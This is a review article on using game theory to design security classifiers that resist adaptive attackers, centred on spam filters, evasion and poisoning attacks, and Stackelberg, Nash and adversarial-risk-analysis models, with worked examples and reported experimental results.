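# Combining machine learning with game theory in security, especially when attackers can alter the training data

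## Learned security classifiers, attackers and games

Many spam filters, malware scanners and network intrusion detectors are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes (here harmful and harmless) by a rule that a learning algorithm derives from labelled examples. They differ from most other uses of machine learning because the people who produce the harmful inputs want the classifier to fail, and they change their behaviour once it is running. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can describe this situation, and researchers have used it to design classifiers since the early 2000s. This work belongs to a wider field called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000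 papers in the field posted between 2021 and July 2024.

### How a spam filter learns

To build a spam filter, the defender who trains and runs it collects emails and labels each one as spam or legitimate. A learning algorithm then searches a family of possible rules for the one with the lowest total error on these labelled emails, the training data. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) write this as minimising the total loss over the training examples plus a penalty on complicated rules. The loss measures how wrong the rule is on each example, and the penalty is included because complicated rules tend to fit accidents of the sample.

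A very simple spam filter gives each word a score and blocks an email if its words' scores add up to more than zero. Suppose "refinance" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam emails and in 2 of 1,000 legitimate ones. Spam is then 100 times as likely to contain it, and its score is ln 100, about 4.6. "Agenda" occurs in 5 of the spam emails and 100 of the legitimate ones, so its score is ln 0.05, about −3.0. An email whose only scored word is "refinance" totals 4.6 and goes to the spam folder. If the spammer adds "agenda" and another word with the same score, the total drops to −1.4 and the email reaches the inbox.

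The defender tests the rule on labelled emails that were not used in training and counts the errors. A false positive is a legitimate email that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam email that it lets through. Losing a legitimate email usually does more harm than reading a spam one, so the defender may weight the two errors differently.

All of this assumes stationarity, which *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defines as future data having the same distribution as the training set. Without stationarity, there is no reason to expect a rule that makes few errors on old email to make few on new email. Testing does not solve this problem, because the test emails normally come from the same collection as the training emails.

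### Data that change because of the classifier

Stationarity often fails even without an attacker. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates exogenous shifts, which have causes outside the model (a hospital's patients get older), from endogenous shifts, which result from using the model. Machine learning has well-established methods for handling gradual change, usually called concept drift. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explained that these methods do not solve the security problem because they allow the data-generating process to change over time but not in a way that depends on the classifier. Spam changed in response to the filters. Early word-based filters worked well until spammers began to insert innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation, and when filters caught those tricks, spammers found others.

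A defender choosing between two spam filters should consider whether email changes for outside reasons or because spammers adapt to the filter. If the reasons are external, both filters would face the same future messages, so the defender can reasonably compare them on last month's mail. If spammers adapt, future mail depends on which filter is installed, and comparing the filters on last month's mail would rank them on messages that neither will receive.

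*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, makes the same point in a later, more general theory that doesn't require an attacker. The theory covers any prediction that changes what it predicts, such as a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto the road it predicted would be clear. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, uses θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once that model is in use. Ordinary training picks the θ with the lowest expected loss on the initial data, but the defender incurs the loss of θ on D(θ). Kehrenberg and colleagues count adversarial attacks as one instance of performative prediction.

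When nobody models the effect, it looks like ordinary drift, and the usual response is to retrain. If the loss and the map D are smooth enough, repeated retraining converges to a stable model, meaning one that is the best choice for the data it produces. A stable model need not be optimal, because a different model might do better on the data that model would produce. When attackers jump from one technique to another, D is not smooth, and retraining can cycle without converging.

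Repeated retraining is the standard remedy for evasion, in which an attacker disguises an input after training so that the classifier passes it. But it leaves more room for poisoning, in which an attacker alters or adds training data so that the learned rule errs in a way the attacker wants. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2006 that a learner that keeps updating gives an adversary the chance to shape the updates, and that slow manipulation may be hard to detect.

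### A game with two detectors

A small example illustrates the basic notions of game theory. A defender has two detectors but can run only one on any given input, and an attacker has two methods. Detector A catches method 1 in 90% of cases and method 2 in 30%. Detector B catches method 1 in 40% and method 2 in 80%.

| Defender's choice | Caught if method 1 | Caught if method 2 | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
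| Always A | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| Always B | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| A with probability 0.4, otherwise B | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. If the defender's payoff is the share of attacks caught and the attacker's payoff is minus that share, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes this a zero-sum game.

Running the same detector every time is a pure strategy. Against A, the attacker uses method 2 and the defender catches 30% of attacks; against B, the attacker uses method 1 and the defender catches 40%. The best fixed detector therefore guarantees 40%. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and this game has none in pure strategies. If the defender runs A, the attacker moves to method 2, which makes B the better detector. Once the defender switches to B, the attacker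 moves to method 1, which makes A better again. Rasmusen (2005) works through the same kind of cycle with a government that decides whether to give aid and a pauper who decides whether to work. Naive retraining can produce this cycle too. A defender who always switches to the detector that did best on the latest attacks, and who faces an attacker quick to adapt, will alternate between catching 30% and catching 40%.

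Now let the defender choose at random, running A with probability *p* and B otherwise. This is a mixed strategy. The expected catch rates are:

- against method 1: 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p*
- against method 2: 0.3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p*

Raising *p* increases the detection rate against method 1 but lowers it against method 2. The lower of the two rates is highest when they are equal, at 0.4 + 0.5*p* = 0.8 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4 and a rate of 0.6. The defender then catches 60% of attacks whichever method the attacker uses. That is 20 percentage points more than the best fixed detector catches in its worst case, and it requires no new detectors or data.

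The defender can't do better than that against a competent opponent. An attacker who uses each method half the time faces a catch rate of (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 from A and (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6 from B. By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the highest catch rate the defender can guarantee equals the lowest cap the attacker can put on it. This rate is called the value of the game, and the two mixtures together form its Nash equilibrium.

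In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes the commitment before responding. This often describes security well, because attackers can study a filter or patrol routine that is in place before they attack. Conitzer (2016) shows in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that in two-player zero-sum games the best mixed strategy to commit to is the Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender loses nothing by letting the attacker know that *p* is 0.4. This holds only if the attacker sees the probabilities but not which detector is running on a particular input. An attacker who can find that out will use method 2 against A and method 1 against B, which lowers the catch rate to 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 40% = 36%, below the 40% from running B all the time.

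Outside zero-sum games the order of moves can change the result. Conitzer's example has a leader who picks Up or Down and a follower who picks Left or Right, with these payoffs (leader's first):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up always gives the leader one unit more than Down. If both players move at once, the follower expects Up and plays Left, so the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to Down, the follower does better by playing Right, and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing Down with a probability just over one half, the follower still does better by playing Right, and the leader gets almost 2.5 on average.

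The gain in Conitzer's game depends on the leader being right about what the follower wants, whereas the detector game's 60% holds against any attacker because it depends only on the catch rates. If Conitzer's follower plays Left after all, the near-even mixture gives the leader only about 0.5, half of what the leader would have had without committing to a strategy. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the defender generally needs to know the attacker's payoffs to compute the best commitment, while the attacker needs only to observe what the defender committed to.

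### The game between a learner and an attacker

In the detector example the catch rates were given. In a learning system they come out of the training data, which the attacker may be able to reach. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe the whole interaction as a game in four steps:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm, *H*.
2. The attacker, who may know *H*, chooses a procedure for corrupting the training data, A(train), and another for corrupting the data on which the classifier will have to work, A(eval).
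3. Learning takes place. *H* turns the training data, contamination included, into a classifier *f*.
4. Evaluation takes place. The classifier labels the new data, again contamination included, and the players compare its labels with the true ones.

Here the defender commits to a learning procedure, *H*, and only indirectly to the classifier it produces. *H* must therefore include from the start any plans for handling suspicious training examples or for randomising. The attacker moves second, as in a Stackelberg game. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, much as cryptographers assume that the enemy knows the cipher.

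They sort attacks along three axes. *Influence* is whether the attacker can affect training. A causative attack does so, while an exploratory attack only probes the finished classifier or sends it disguised inputs. *Security violation* is the type of harm. An integrity attack gets harmful inputs accepted, an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable, and a privacy attack extracts confidential information from the learner. *Specificity* ranges from targeted attacks on one or a few inputs to indiscriminate attacks, where any error of the right kind serves the attacker.

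Leaving privacy aside, the axes give eight classes of attack, which Barreno and colleagues illustrated in 2010 with a spam filter. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send the advertisement "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that records only which words occur, so if the defender trains on the harmless version as legitimate mail, the advertisement later gets through. In a causative availability attack, the spammer puts ordinary words into obvious spam so that the retrained filter blocks ordinary mail. In an exploratory attack, the spammer obfuscates a message to get it past the filter (integrity) or floods somebody's inbox (availability). Each of these attacks can target a single message or victim, or a broad class of them.

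The influence axis determines which moves the attacker has in the game. In an exploratory attack, there is no A(train), so the classifier is trained on clean data and the attacker controls only the data it receives afterwards. In a causative attack, the attacker uses A(train) to influence *f* itself and may also use A(eval). The other two axes determine the payoffs because they specify which errors benefit the attacker.

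In the detector example, an attacker limited to evasion can only choose a column of the table, but one who can also poison the training data can change the numbers in it. If the attacker adds enough misleading examples to lower detector B's catch rate on method 1 from 40% to 10%, a defender who knows this can recalculate, run A with a probability of about 0.54, and still guarantee a 53% catch rate. A defender who doesn't know keeps using A with probability 0.4, and now catches method 1 in only 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10% = 42% of cases. Most of that defender's loss comes from using the outdated table. Huang and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this type on the spam filter SpamBayes and on a detector of anomalous network traffic.

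The poisoning budget is the number or share of training examples that the attacker can alter or add. The attacker must have some limit for the problem to make sense. Barreno and colleagues remark that if the attacker has arbitrary control of all the training data, it is hard to see how the learner could learn anything useful.

The terms have changed somewhat since. Vassilev and colleagues keep availability, integrity and privacy as the attacker's goals, but they call attacks during training "poisoning" instead of "causative" and attacks on the deployed model "evasion" instead of "exploratory". They date the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against a generator of computer worm signatures, and 2008, against spam classification. They describe the backdoor attack as the only type in the literature that requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. The attacker plants a pattern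 in the training data, then adds the same pattern to the inputs they want to get through.

Whether the game is zero-sum is a modelling choice. Barreno and colleagues assume for ease of exposition that every cost to the defender is a similar benefit to the attacker, and say that their arguments extend to other costs. Real attackers have their own expenses and aims. A spammer who garbles a message to get it past the filter gains nothing if the message no longer sells the product. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the games in deployed physical-security systems are not zero-sum. The zero-sum assumption does more than simplify the exposition, because it frees the defender from having to know what the attacker wants.

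### The argument for combining the two

Game theory can improve classifier design by modelling how attackers will respond to a classifier. Without such a model, the defender chooses a classifier that minimises errors on the inputs that existed before anyone had a reason to evade it. The defender should instead predict the inputs that attackers would produce in response to each candidate classifier, along with any changes they could make to the training data, and choose the candidate that performs best under those conditions.

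Attackers who adapt clearly violate stationarity, the assumption that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. Huang and colleagues call such violations the "fundamental vulnerability" of learning algorithms. Using game theory as the remedy needs more justification, because a wrong model of the attacker also leads to a classifier chosen for the wrong data. Dalvi and colleagues, who argued for the game-theoretic view, acknowledged two problems in 2004. Equilibrium strategies assume that the opponent plays optimally, which they thought highly unrealistic for spam, and computing an equilibrium is generally intractable because the number of possible classifiers is astronomical. In zero-sum games the first problem matters much less, because an equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds even if the opponent makes mistakes, but the difficulty of computing the equilibrium remains.

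*Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025) restates the argument for malware and network intrusion, and reports that earlier game-theoretic methods can improve performance on adversarial data in experiments. But it considers only attackers who face a classifier that is already trained, and Dalvi and colleagues likewise assumed that nobody had tampered with the training set. Methods that work against evasion may not work against poisoning, where the defender has to estimate the game from data that the attacker has altered.

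The work described so far uses game theory to choose a classifier, but learning can also be used to estimate the unknown parameters of a game. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a randomized schedule for limited guards or inspections, such as the police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the attacker then picks a target. Korzhyk and colleagues observe that in practice the defender generally does not know the attacker's payoffs exactly. One way to estimate them is from records of past attacks, though the attackers may have known that their actions were being recorded.

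## Games against attackers who disguise their inputs

Evasion leaves the training data clean, so the defender must predict how attackers will change their inputs once the classifier is running. Dalvi and colleagues first treated this problem systematically in 2004. Their spam filter uses naive Bayes, which adds up word scores like the filter described earlier, as though words occurred independently.

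### The cheapest disguise

Both players have a payoff for every combination of a message's true class *y* and the label it receives. Let *x* be the original message, A(*x*) the version the spammer sends, and C(A(*x*)) the filter's label. On average over all messages, each player wants to maximise:

- defender: U_C(C(A(*x*)), *y*) − the cost of measuring the features that the filter uses
- spammer: U_A(C(A(*x*)), *y*) − W(*x*, A(*x*))

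W is the total cost of the changes, and the spammer can change only spam. Measuring features costs almost nothing for email, but in fields like counter-terrorism, collecting a single feature may take many staff and expensive equipment.

The defender's payoffs determine how suspicious a message must be before the filter blocks it. In the experiments, the defender gains 1 for each correct label, loses 1 for each spam email delivered, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate email blocked. Blocking is worthwhile if the odds that a message is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, with the smallest penalty, and 500.5 to 1 with the largest.

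Each change a spammer can make to a blocked message has a cost and lowers the message's score by some amount. To get the message through, the spammer must find the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the score down to the threshold. This is an integer program, because each change is either made or not made, and it closely resembles the knapsack problem of packing items with different weights and values. It is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Dalvi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by rounding the scores to a grid and building the answer from the lowest-cost way to achieve each smaller reduction.

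The earlier message scores 4.6 because it contains "refinance", so a filter that blocks anything above zero would block it. Suppose the spammer can add three words, and each added letter lowers the spammer's payoff by 0.1.

| Words added | Letters | Cost | New score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agenda | 6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | blocked |
| minutes | 7 | 0.7 | 1.8 | blocked |
| conference | 10 | 1.0 | −0.1 | delivered |
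| agenda, minutes | 13 | 1.3 | −1.2 | delivered |
| agenda, conference | 16 | 1.6 | −3.1 | delivered |

"Agenda" gives the largest reduction per letter, followed by "conference". A spammer who adds words in that order until the message passes adds 16 letters, although "conference" alone would have been enough. If every word had the same cost, the spammer could add the words with the largest reductions first. The spammer uses the lowest-cost disguise only if delivery is worth more than that cost, here 1.0, and otherwise sends the message unchanged.

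### The defender's reply

In the filter's calculation, disguises change only how often each text occurs among spam. The defender recalculates this frequency for each text by adding up the original frequencies of all the spam messages that the spammer would turn into it, including the text itself if the spammer would send it unchanged.

In the example, "refinance" occurs in 20% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail. "Conference" has a score of −4.7 because it occurs in 0.1% of spam and 11% of legitimate mail. The two words appear together in 0.02% of undisguised spam and 0.022% of legitimate mail, so based on these words alone, the ordinary filter narrowly lets such messages through. But if the spammer adds "conference" to every "refinance" message, about 20% of spam will contain both words, roughly 900 times the rate in legitimate mail. The score of the disguised message rises from −0.1 to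 6.8, and the revised filter blocks it.

The revised filter also lets through every message that contains "refinance" without "conference", because a spammer who plays optimally never sends one. It therefore delivers 0.178% of legitimate mail that the original filter blocked, and blocks only the 0.022% that contains both words. But it also lets through any spam sent without the disguise, so it is better than the original only if spammers do roughly what the model predicts.

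Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on two email collections. The larger, Ling-Spam, has 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer gained 20 for each spam delivered, enough to pay for 20 added words, 200 added characters or 20 replacements of a word by a synonym. With the penalty for blocking a legitimate email set at 10, the numbers of spam messages delivered were:

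| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Revised filter |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not reported |
| Adding words, each at the same cost | 481 | 93 |
| Adding words, cost by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When spammers could add words at a fixed cost per word, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, while the revised filter did about as well as the ordinary filter did without an attack. The revised filter blocked no legitimate messages in the two word-adding settings and one in the synonym setting, compared with two for the ordinary filter. As in the "refinance" example, it blocked fewer because legitimate messages that look like undisguised spam are less suspicious when spammers disguise everything.

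These results apply to a defender who predicts the attack correctly. The simulated spammer had exactly the costs and payoffs assumed in the revised filter, and disguised its messages to get past the ordinary filter without expecting that filter to change.

The researchers also let the two sides continue for many rounds. In the setting where all words cost the same, the defender's payoff eventually alternated between two values. Words that spammers add become common in spam, so the filter stops treating them as signs of legitimate email and spammers drop them. The words then become rare in spam again, which makes them useful for disguising it.

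An equilibrium would avoid this alternation. Dalvi and colleagues state a theorem that one always exists in a simplified game where each change either costs one unit or is impossible. But computing it requires the exact probability of every possible message, and the general game has too many possible classifiers. Even five yes-or-no features allow 32 different messages and more than four billion ways to divide them into spam and legitimate mail. The researchers therefore analysed one attack followed by one reply instead.

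### Conflicting aims that are not exact opposites

Treating the game as zero-sum means choosing the filter whose loss is lowest when the attacker does as much damage as possible. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer accept this approach when the opponent wants to cause harm or has unknown aims, but consider it too pessimistic when the opponent has a different goal.

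A later example is a fraudster who wants to profit from stolen account details. The email provider wants to catch spam without blocking legitimate messages. Its aims conflict with the fraudster's but are not the exact opposite, because blocking a legitimate email harms the provider without benefiting the fraudster. A filter designed for the worst case may therefore lose accuracy by guarding against changes that no fraudster would find worthwhile.

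The 2004 spam game was already non-zero-sum, because the defender lost at least 10 units of utility for each legitimate message it blocked, while the spammer gained nothing. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) nevertheless list it among the zero-sum approaches in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*.

In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer tested whether it matters if the defender's and spammer's losses are directly opposed. When they were, the equilibrium filter and a worst-case method performed about equally well. They then changed the costs so that the provider paid to store each undetected message in proportion to its size, while the spammer cared equally about every spam message. Here the equilibrium filter gave a better trade-off between storage and delivered legitimate mail at almost every threshold. Ordinary filters that included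 the storage costs came second, so the improvement did not come only from taking message size into account.

### A defender who moves first

In the 2004 model, the defender responds to an attack on the previous filter. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011), the defender instead chooses a filter by predicting the response to it. The defender is the leader in a Stackelberg game, and the follower is a single "sender" who represents everyone who writes email, legitimate or not.

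The filter is a list of weights *w*. It multiplies each of a message's features by its weight, adds up the results to get a score *w*·*x*, and blocks the message if the score is positive. After seeing *w*, the sender changes each message *x*ᵢ into a new version *z*ᵢ. The players' costs are:

- defender: D(*w*, *z*) = the weighted sum of the filter's losses on the messages *z*ᵢ + (ρ_D/2)‖*w*‖²
- sender: S(*w*, *z*) = the weighted sum of the sender's losses at the scores *w*·*z*ᵢ + (ρ_S/2) × the average of ‖*z*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ‖²

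The last term in the defender's cost penalises large weights. The last term in the sender's cost is the price of rewriting, which rises with the square of the distance between the old and new versions. A high ρ_S means that changes are expensive. The defender solves

min over *w* of max over *z* of D(*w*, *z*), where *z* must minimise S(*w*, *z*).

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation that contains another player's optimisation as a constraint. The "max" means that when several responses suit the sender equally well, the defender plans for the most damaging one.

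The messages *z*ᵢ are the defender's training emails as they would look after the sender had responded, and the defender uses them to predict future mail. The sender does not alter the training set itself. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*, a 2026 paper on solving these games faster, loosely says that the attacker "manipulates training data", which makes an evasion game sound like a poisoning game.

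Bilevel problems are hard to solve even when everything in them is linear. Brückner and Scheffer make this one manageable by assuming that the sender's loss is smooth and convex (it curves upwards or is straight) and that the sender can reach any point in feature space. The sender then has exactly one best response, which is to move each message in a straight line against the weight vector, because that direction lowers the score most for a given distance. The distance follows from an equation that the defender can include in the training problem.

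The simplest case is a sender whose loss equals the score. If all messages count equally, the sender's best response is to subtract *w*/ρ_S from every message, which lowers every score by ‖*w*‖²/ρ_S. With weights *w* = (2, 1) and ρ_S = 10, the sender subtracts (0.2, 0.1) from each message's features. The score falls by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so a message with an original score of 0.3 ends at −0.2 and gets through.

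The defender can't fix this by making the weights larger. Doubling them to (4, 2) doubles the message's original score to 0.6 but quadruples the reduction to 2, so the message ends at −1.4. Instead, the defender should leave a wider margin on the spam side of the boundary. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard classification method, usually tries to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1. When every score will fall by 0.5, these targets become 1.5 and −0.5. Brückner and Scheffer show that this version of their game is equivalent to an existing method, the SVM with uneven margins. Game theory here adds a reason for the uneven margins and a way to set them.

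A sender with linear loss also rewrites legitimate mail that would have been delivered anyway. The logistic version corrects this by using the loss ln(1 + e^score), which is close to zero for messages that easily pass the filter. With the same weights and ρ_S, a score of 3 falls by about 0.46, while a score of −3 falls by only about 0.02. The message that scored 0.3 falls to about 0.04 and remains blocked. In the researchers' check with ρ_S = 4, the model predicted that the sender would add an average of 14.6 words to each spam message and 1.4 to each legitimate one, although nothing in the model identified which messages were spam.

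### When both players choose at once

The Stackelberg model assumes that the sender fully knows the filter. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, call this a pessimistic approximation because email providers don't publish their filters. In their alternative, which develops the 2009 paper, each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, and they look for a Nash equilibrium. Each player chooses a single action, so the model leaves out filters that pick at random among several classifiers.

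The equilibrium should be unique if it is to be a useful guide for the defender. If there are two equilibria and each player prepares for a different one, the resulting pair of strategies can be arbitrarily bad for both. The 2009 paper included a theorem that the equilibrium is unique when both losses are convex and smooth and one rises with the score while the other falls. Kanzow later found a mistake in the proof. The proof split a large matrix into two parts, showed that each part had eigenvalues with positive real parts, and concluded that the sum had the required property, but this does not follow.

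The 2012 paper replaces the theorem with one that has stricter conditions. The two losses must have the same curvature at every score, and the penalties must be large enough in combination. For the logistic version with equally weighted messages, it is enough that ρ_D × ρ_S is at least 1, where ρ_D is the defender's penalty on large weights and ρ_S is the attacker's penalty for changing messages. To meet this condition, ρ_D must be at least 0.1 if ρ_S is 10, and at least 1 if ρ_S is 1. The defender should therefore rely less on fine details of the training data when messages are easier to change.

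The players' objectives can still differ, because each may weight individual messages differently. But the curvature condition rules out many objectives an attacker might have. When Brückner and colleagues violated the penalty condition by a factor of up to four, their algorithms still reached the same solution from different starting points. With larger violations, some runs failed to converge or began to approach different equilibria.

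### Tests on later email

Brückner and Scheffer compared the models on four email collections: 169,612 emails from a service provider, 128,117 from mailing lists, 108,178 private emails and 75,496 from the public research collection TREC 2007. The first three each cover about three to seven years, and TREC 2007 covers three months. They trained each filter on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages drawn from the oldest 4,000 emails, repeating this 20 times with different samples. They then tested the filters on all later emails, divided into 20 consecutive periods.

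The filters were compared in each period by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that are spam. A filter won a comparison if its F-measure was higher by a statistically significant margin. Each pair of methods was compared 80 times.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic Stackelberg against ordinary SVM | 69 | 6 | 5 |
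| Logistic Stackelberg against ordinary logistic regression | 57 | 5 | 18 |
| Logistic Stackelberg against worst-case Stackelberg | 48 | 9 | 23 |
| Logistic Stackelberg against Nash | 16 | 14 | 50 |
| Nash against ordinary SVM | 72 | 0 | 8 |

Modelling the sender clearly helped, and the logistic model usually did better than the version that assumed the sender wanted to do as much damage as possible. The order of moves made little difference, and the Nash model had a slightly better record against the ordinary SVM than the Stackelberg model did. However, the 80 comparisons are not independent, because they come from four collections and reuse the same trained filters in every period.

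The game-based filters' advantage over ordinary filters also shrank as the training set, drawn from the service provider's mail, grew from 50 to 3,200 emails. The game-based filters took much longer to train, up to 150 times as long for one algorithm in the 2012 paper. On TREC 2007, most methods performed about equally well. The researchers attribute this to the short collection period, which gave email little time to change.

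None of the test messages was written in response to these filters, since spammers were trying to get past the ones email providers were using at the time. The experiment therefore shows that the game-based filters cope better with later email. A method that assumes spam will move towards legitimate mail may do this well simply because spam did move in that direction. The experiment doesn't test how the filters would perform against an opponent who studies them and responds.

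Brückner and colleagues came closer to answering it with a simulated sender, who either left the messages alone or made the changes predicted by the Nash equilibrium. The F-measures for the logistic filters were:

| Collection | Unchanged mail: ordinary | Unchanged mail: Nash | Changed mail: ordinary | Changed mail: Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
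| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Private | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

The Nash filter is worth using only if an attack is likely enough, and the threshold varies widely even among these four collections. On the service provider's mail, the filter loses 0.033 if the sender does nothing and gains 0.013 if the sender attacks, so it has the higher average only if the probability of an attack is above about 72%. The threshold is about 65% for the private emails but only about 14% for the other two collections.

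The simulation also favored the Nash filter because the simulated sender made exactly the changes that the filter's model predicted. But the sender did not look for the best attack on the ordinary filter, and one that did might have widened the gap between the two filters.

### Responses that are hard to predict

The Stackelberg model depends on the sender having a single best response, which requires that the sender can move a message to any point in the feature space. This is impossible when the features record whether each word is present, because a word is either in the email or not. Brückner and Scheffer therefore first convert the word lists into a smaller set of continuous features.

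Benfield and colleagues keep the original words. Their attacker chooses the probability that each word appears, then generates messages from those probabilities. The defender trains on both real and generated emails, and assumes that an attacker with several equally good options will pick the most harmful one. The attacker's problem is no longer convex, so they instead search for points that satisfy necessary conditions for an optimum. They report that their model predicts later data more accurately than the 2011 model, both on emails and on a collection of about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews.

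Their proof that the attacker can have more than one best response is less significant than it sounds. It relies on two settings of the attacker's parameters that generate the same message, and which one was used makes no difference to the defender. The loss of convexity matters more, because a method that assumes convexity may settle on a response that the attacker would not choose.

*A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) applies another solution method to spam, using four public email collections. It assumes that every sender wants their email delivered. Better algorithms can solve larger and more realistic games, but the defender still has to specify what the attacker wants and what penalty the attacker incurs for each change.

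### Attackers whose payoffs are unknown

In the models above, the players' payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that every player knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. Dalvi and colleagues conceded in 2004 that this was unlikely in practice, but thought that each player could usually make a rough guess at the payoffs.

In the linear example, a defender who believes that ρ_S is 10 when it is really 5 expects scores to fall by 0.5, but they fall by 1. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate this parameter for the logistic model by holding back the most recent part of the training data. Changing the parameter had almost no effect on the F-measure for the held-back mail but a much stronger effect on the later test mail, so they could not tell from the available data which value was right. They used a fixed value of 8 for all four collections.

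Adversarial risk analysis, an approach that Ríos Insua and colleagues introduced in 2009, gives up the attempt to find an equilibrium. It advises only the defender and treats the attacker's decision as an uncertain event, with probabilities that come from thinking through the attacker's problem. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, applied it to the 2004 spam game in four steps:

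1. The defender assigns probability distributions to what the attacker gains from delivery, what each change costs, how much risk the attacker accepts, and how likely the attacker thinks it is that a given message will be blocked.
2. A computer draws a value for each of these, works out the attacker's best disguise for those values, and repeats the process, 1,000 times in the main experiments.
3. The share of draws in which message *x* becomes message *x′* is the estimated probability of that disguise.
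4. When *x′* arrives, the filter adds up the original frequencies of all the spam messages it could have come from, each multiplied by the corresponding probability.

With common knowledge, each of these probabilities would be 0 or 1, which gives the 2004 calculation as a special case. In the "refinance" example, suppose the defender thinks there is a 70% chance that the spammer adds "conference" and a 30% chance that the spammer sends the message unchanged. The disguised message then scores about 6.5 and the undisguised one about 3.5, so the filter blocks both. The filter now catches spammers who don't bother to disguise their messages, but it again blocks legitimate messages that contain "refinance" without "conference".

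The attacker's belief about being blocked is the hardest part to model because it depends on what the attacker thinks the defender believes, which depends on what the defender thinks the attacker believes, and so on without end. Naveiro and colleagues stop after one step. They centre the attacker's belief on the filter's estimate that the message is spam, with some uncertainty around it.

Their main experiment used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, and let the attacker add at most one word to each. Ordinary naive Bayes classified 76.1% of the attacked test set correctly and missed half the spam. The new filter classified 91.9% correctly and missed 17.7% of the spam. When the attacker could add up to two words, a faster approximate version still classified 90.4% correctly on the same collection and 95.8% on Ling-Spam. On a third collection, of Enron emails, it classified only 82.4% correctly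 and blocked 13.2% of legitimate mail, which is far too much for practical use.

Naveiro and colleagues' comparison of this filter with its game-theoretic counterpart bears on the common-knowledge objection. The game-theoretic filter assumed a single fixed value for the attacker's belief about being blocked, and they varied the belief that the simulated attacker really held. When that belief stayed close to the assumed value, the two filters performed similarly if the defender had allowed for only a little uncertainty, but the new filter did worse if the defender had allowed for a lot. When the belief was often far from the assumed value, the new filter was more accurate. Its accuracy stayed above 89% when the errors came from the family of distributions it was designed for, and above 87% when they came from a different one.

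These results support modelling uncertainty when there is a lot of it, but the researchers varied only one unknown, and they centred the defender's distributions for the attacker's gains and costs on the true values. A defender who is confidently wrong about what attackers want could still choose a poor filter. The calculation also grows quickly with the attacker's options. With 54 possible words, a message could have come from at most 55 originals if the attacker adds up to one word, but from as many as 1,486 if the attacker adds up to two.

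Members of the same group have continued this work in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025), which examines attacks on models that express their predictions as probability distributions.

### Strategic classification

A related field, strategic classification, studies people, such as loan applicants, who change their features to get a favourable decision. Its standard model of behaviour closely resembles the spammer's rule from 2004. In *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025), for instance, a person the classifier would reject moves to the accepted point with the lowest cost if that cost is below 1, and otherwise does not move. The learning algorithm has access to the cost of every move, so it needs the same kind of information as the spam models.

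Other recent papers relax different parts of this model. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines what happens when people can't see the current classifier but still try to influence its decision. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) lets the classifier decline to decide, but penalizes it for doing so. An intrusion detection system could abstain by passing uncertain cases to a human investigator, an option the spam games leave out.

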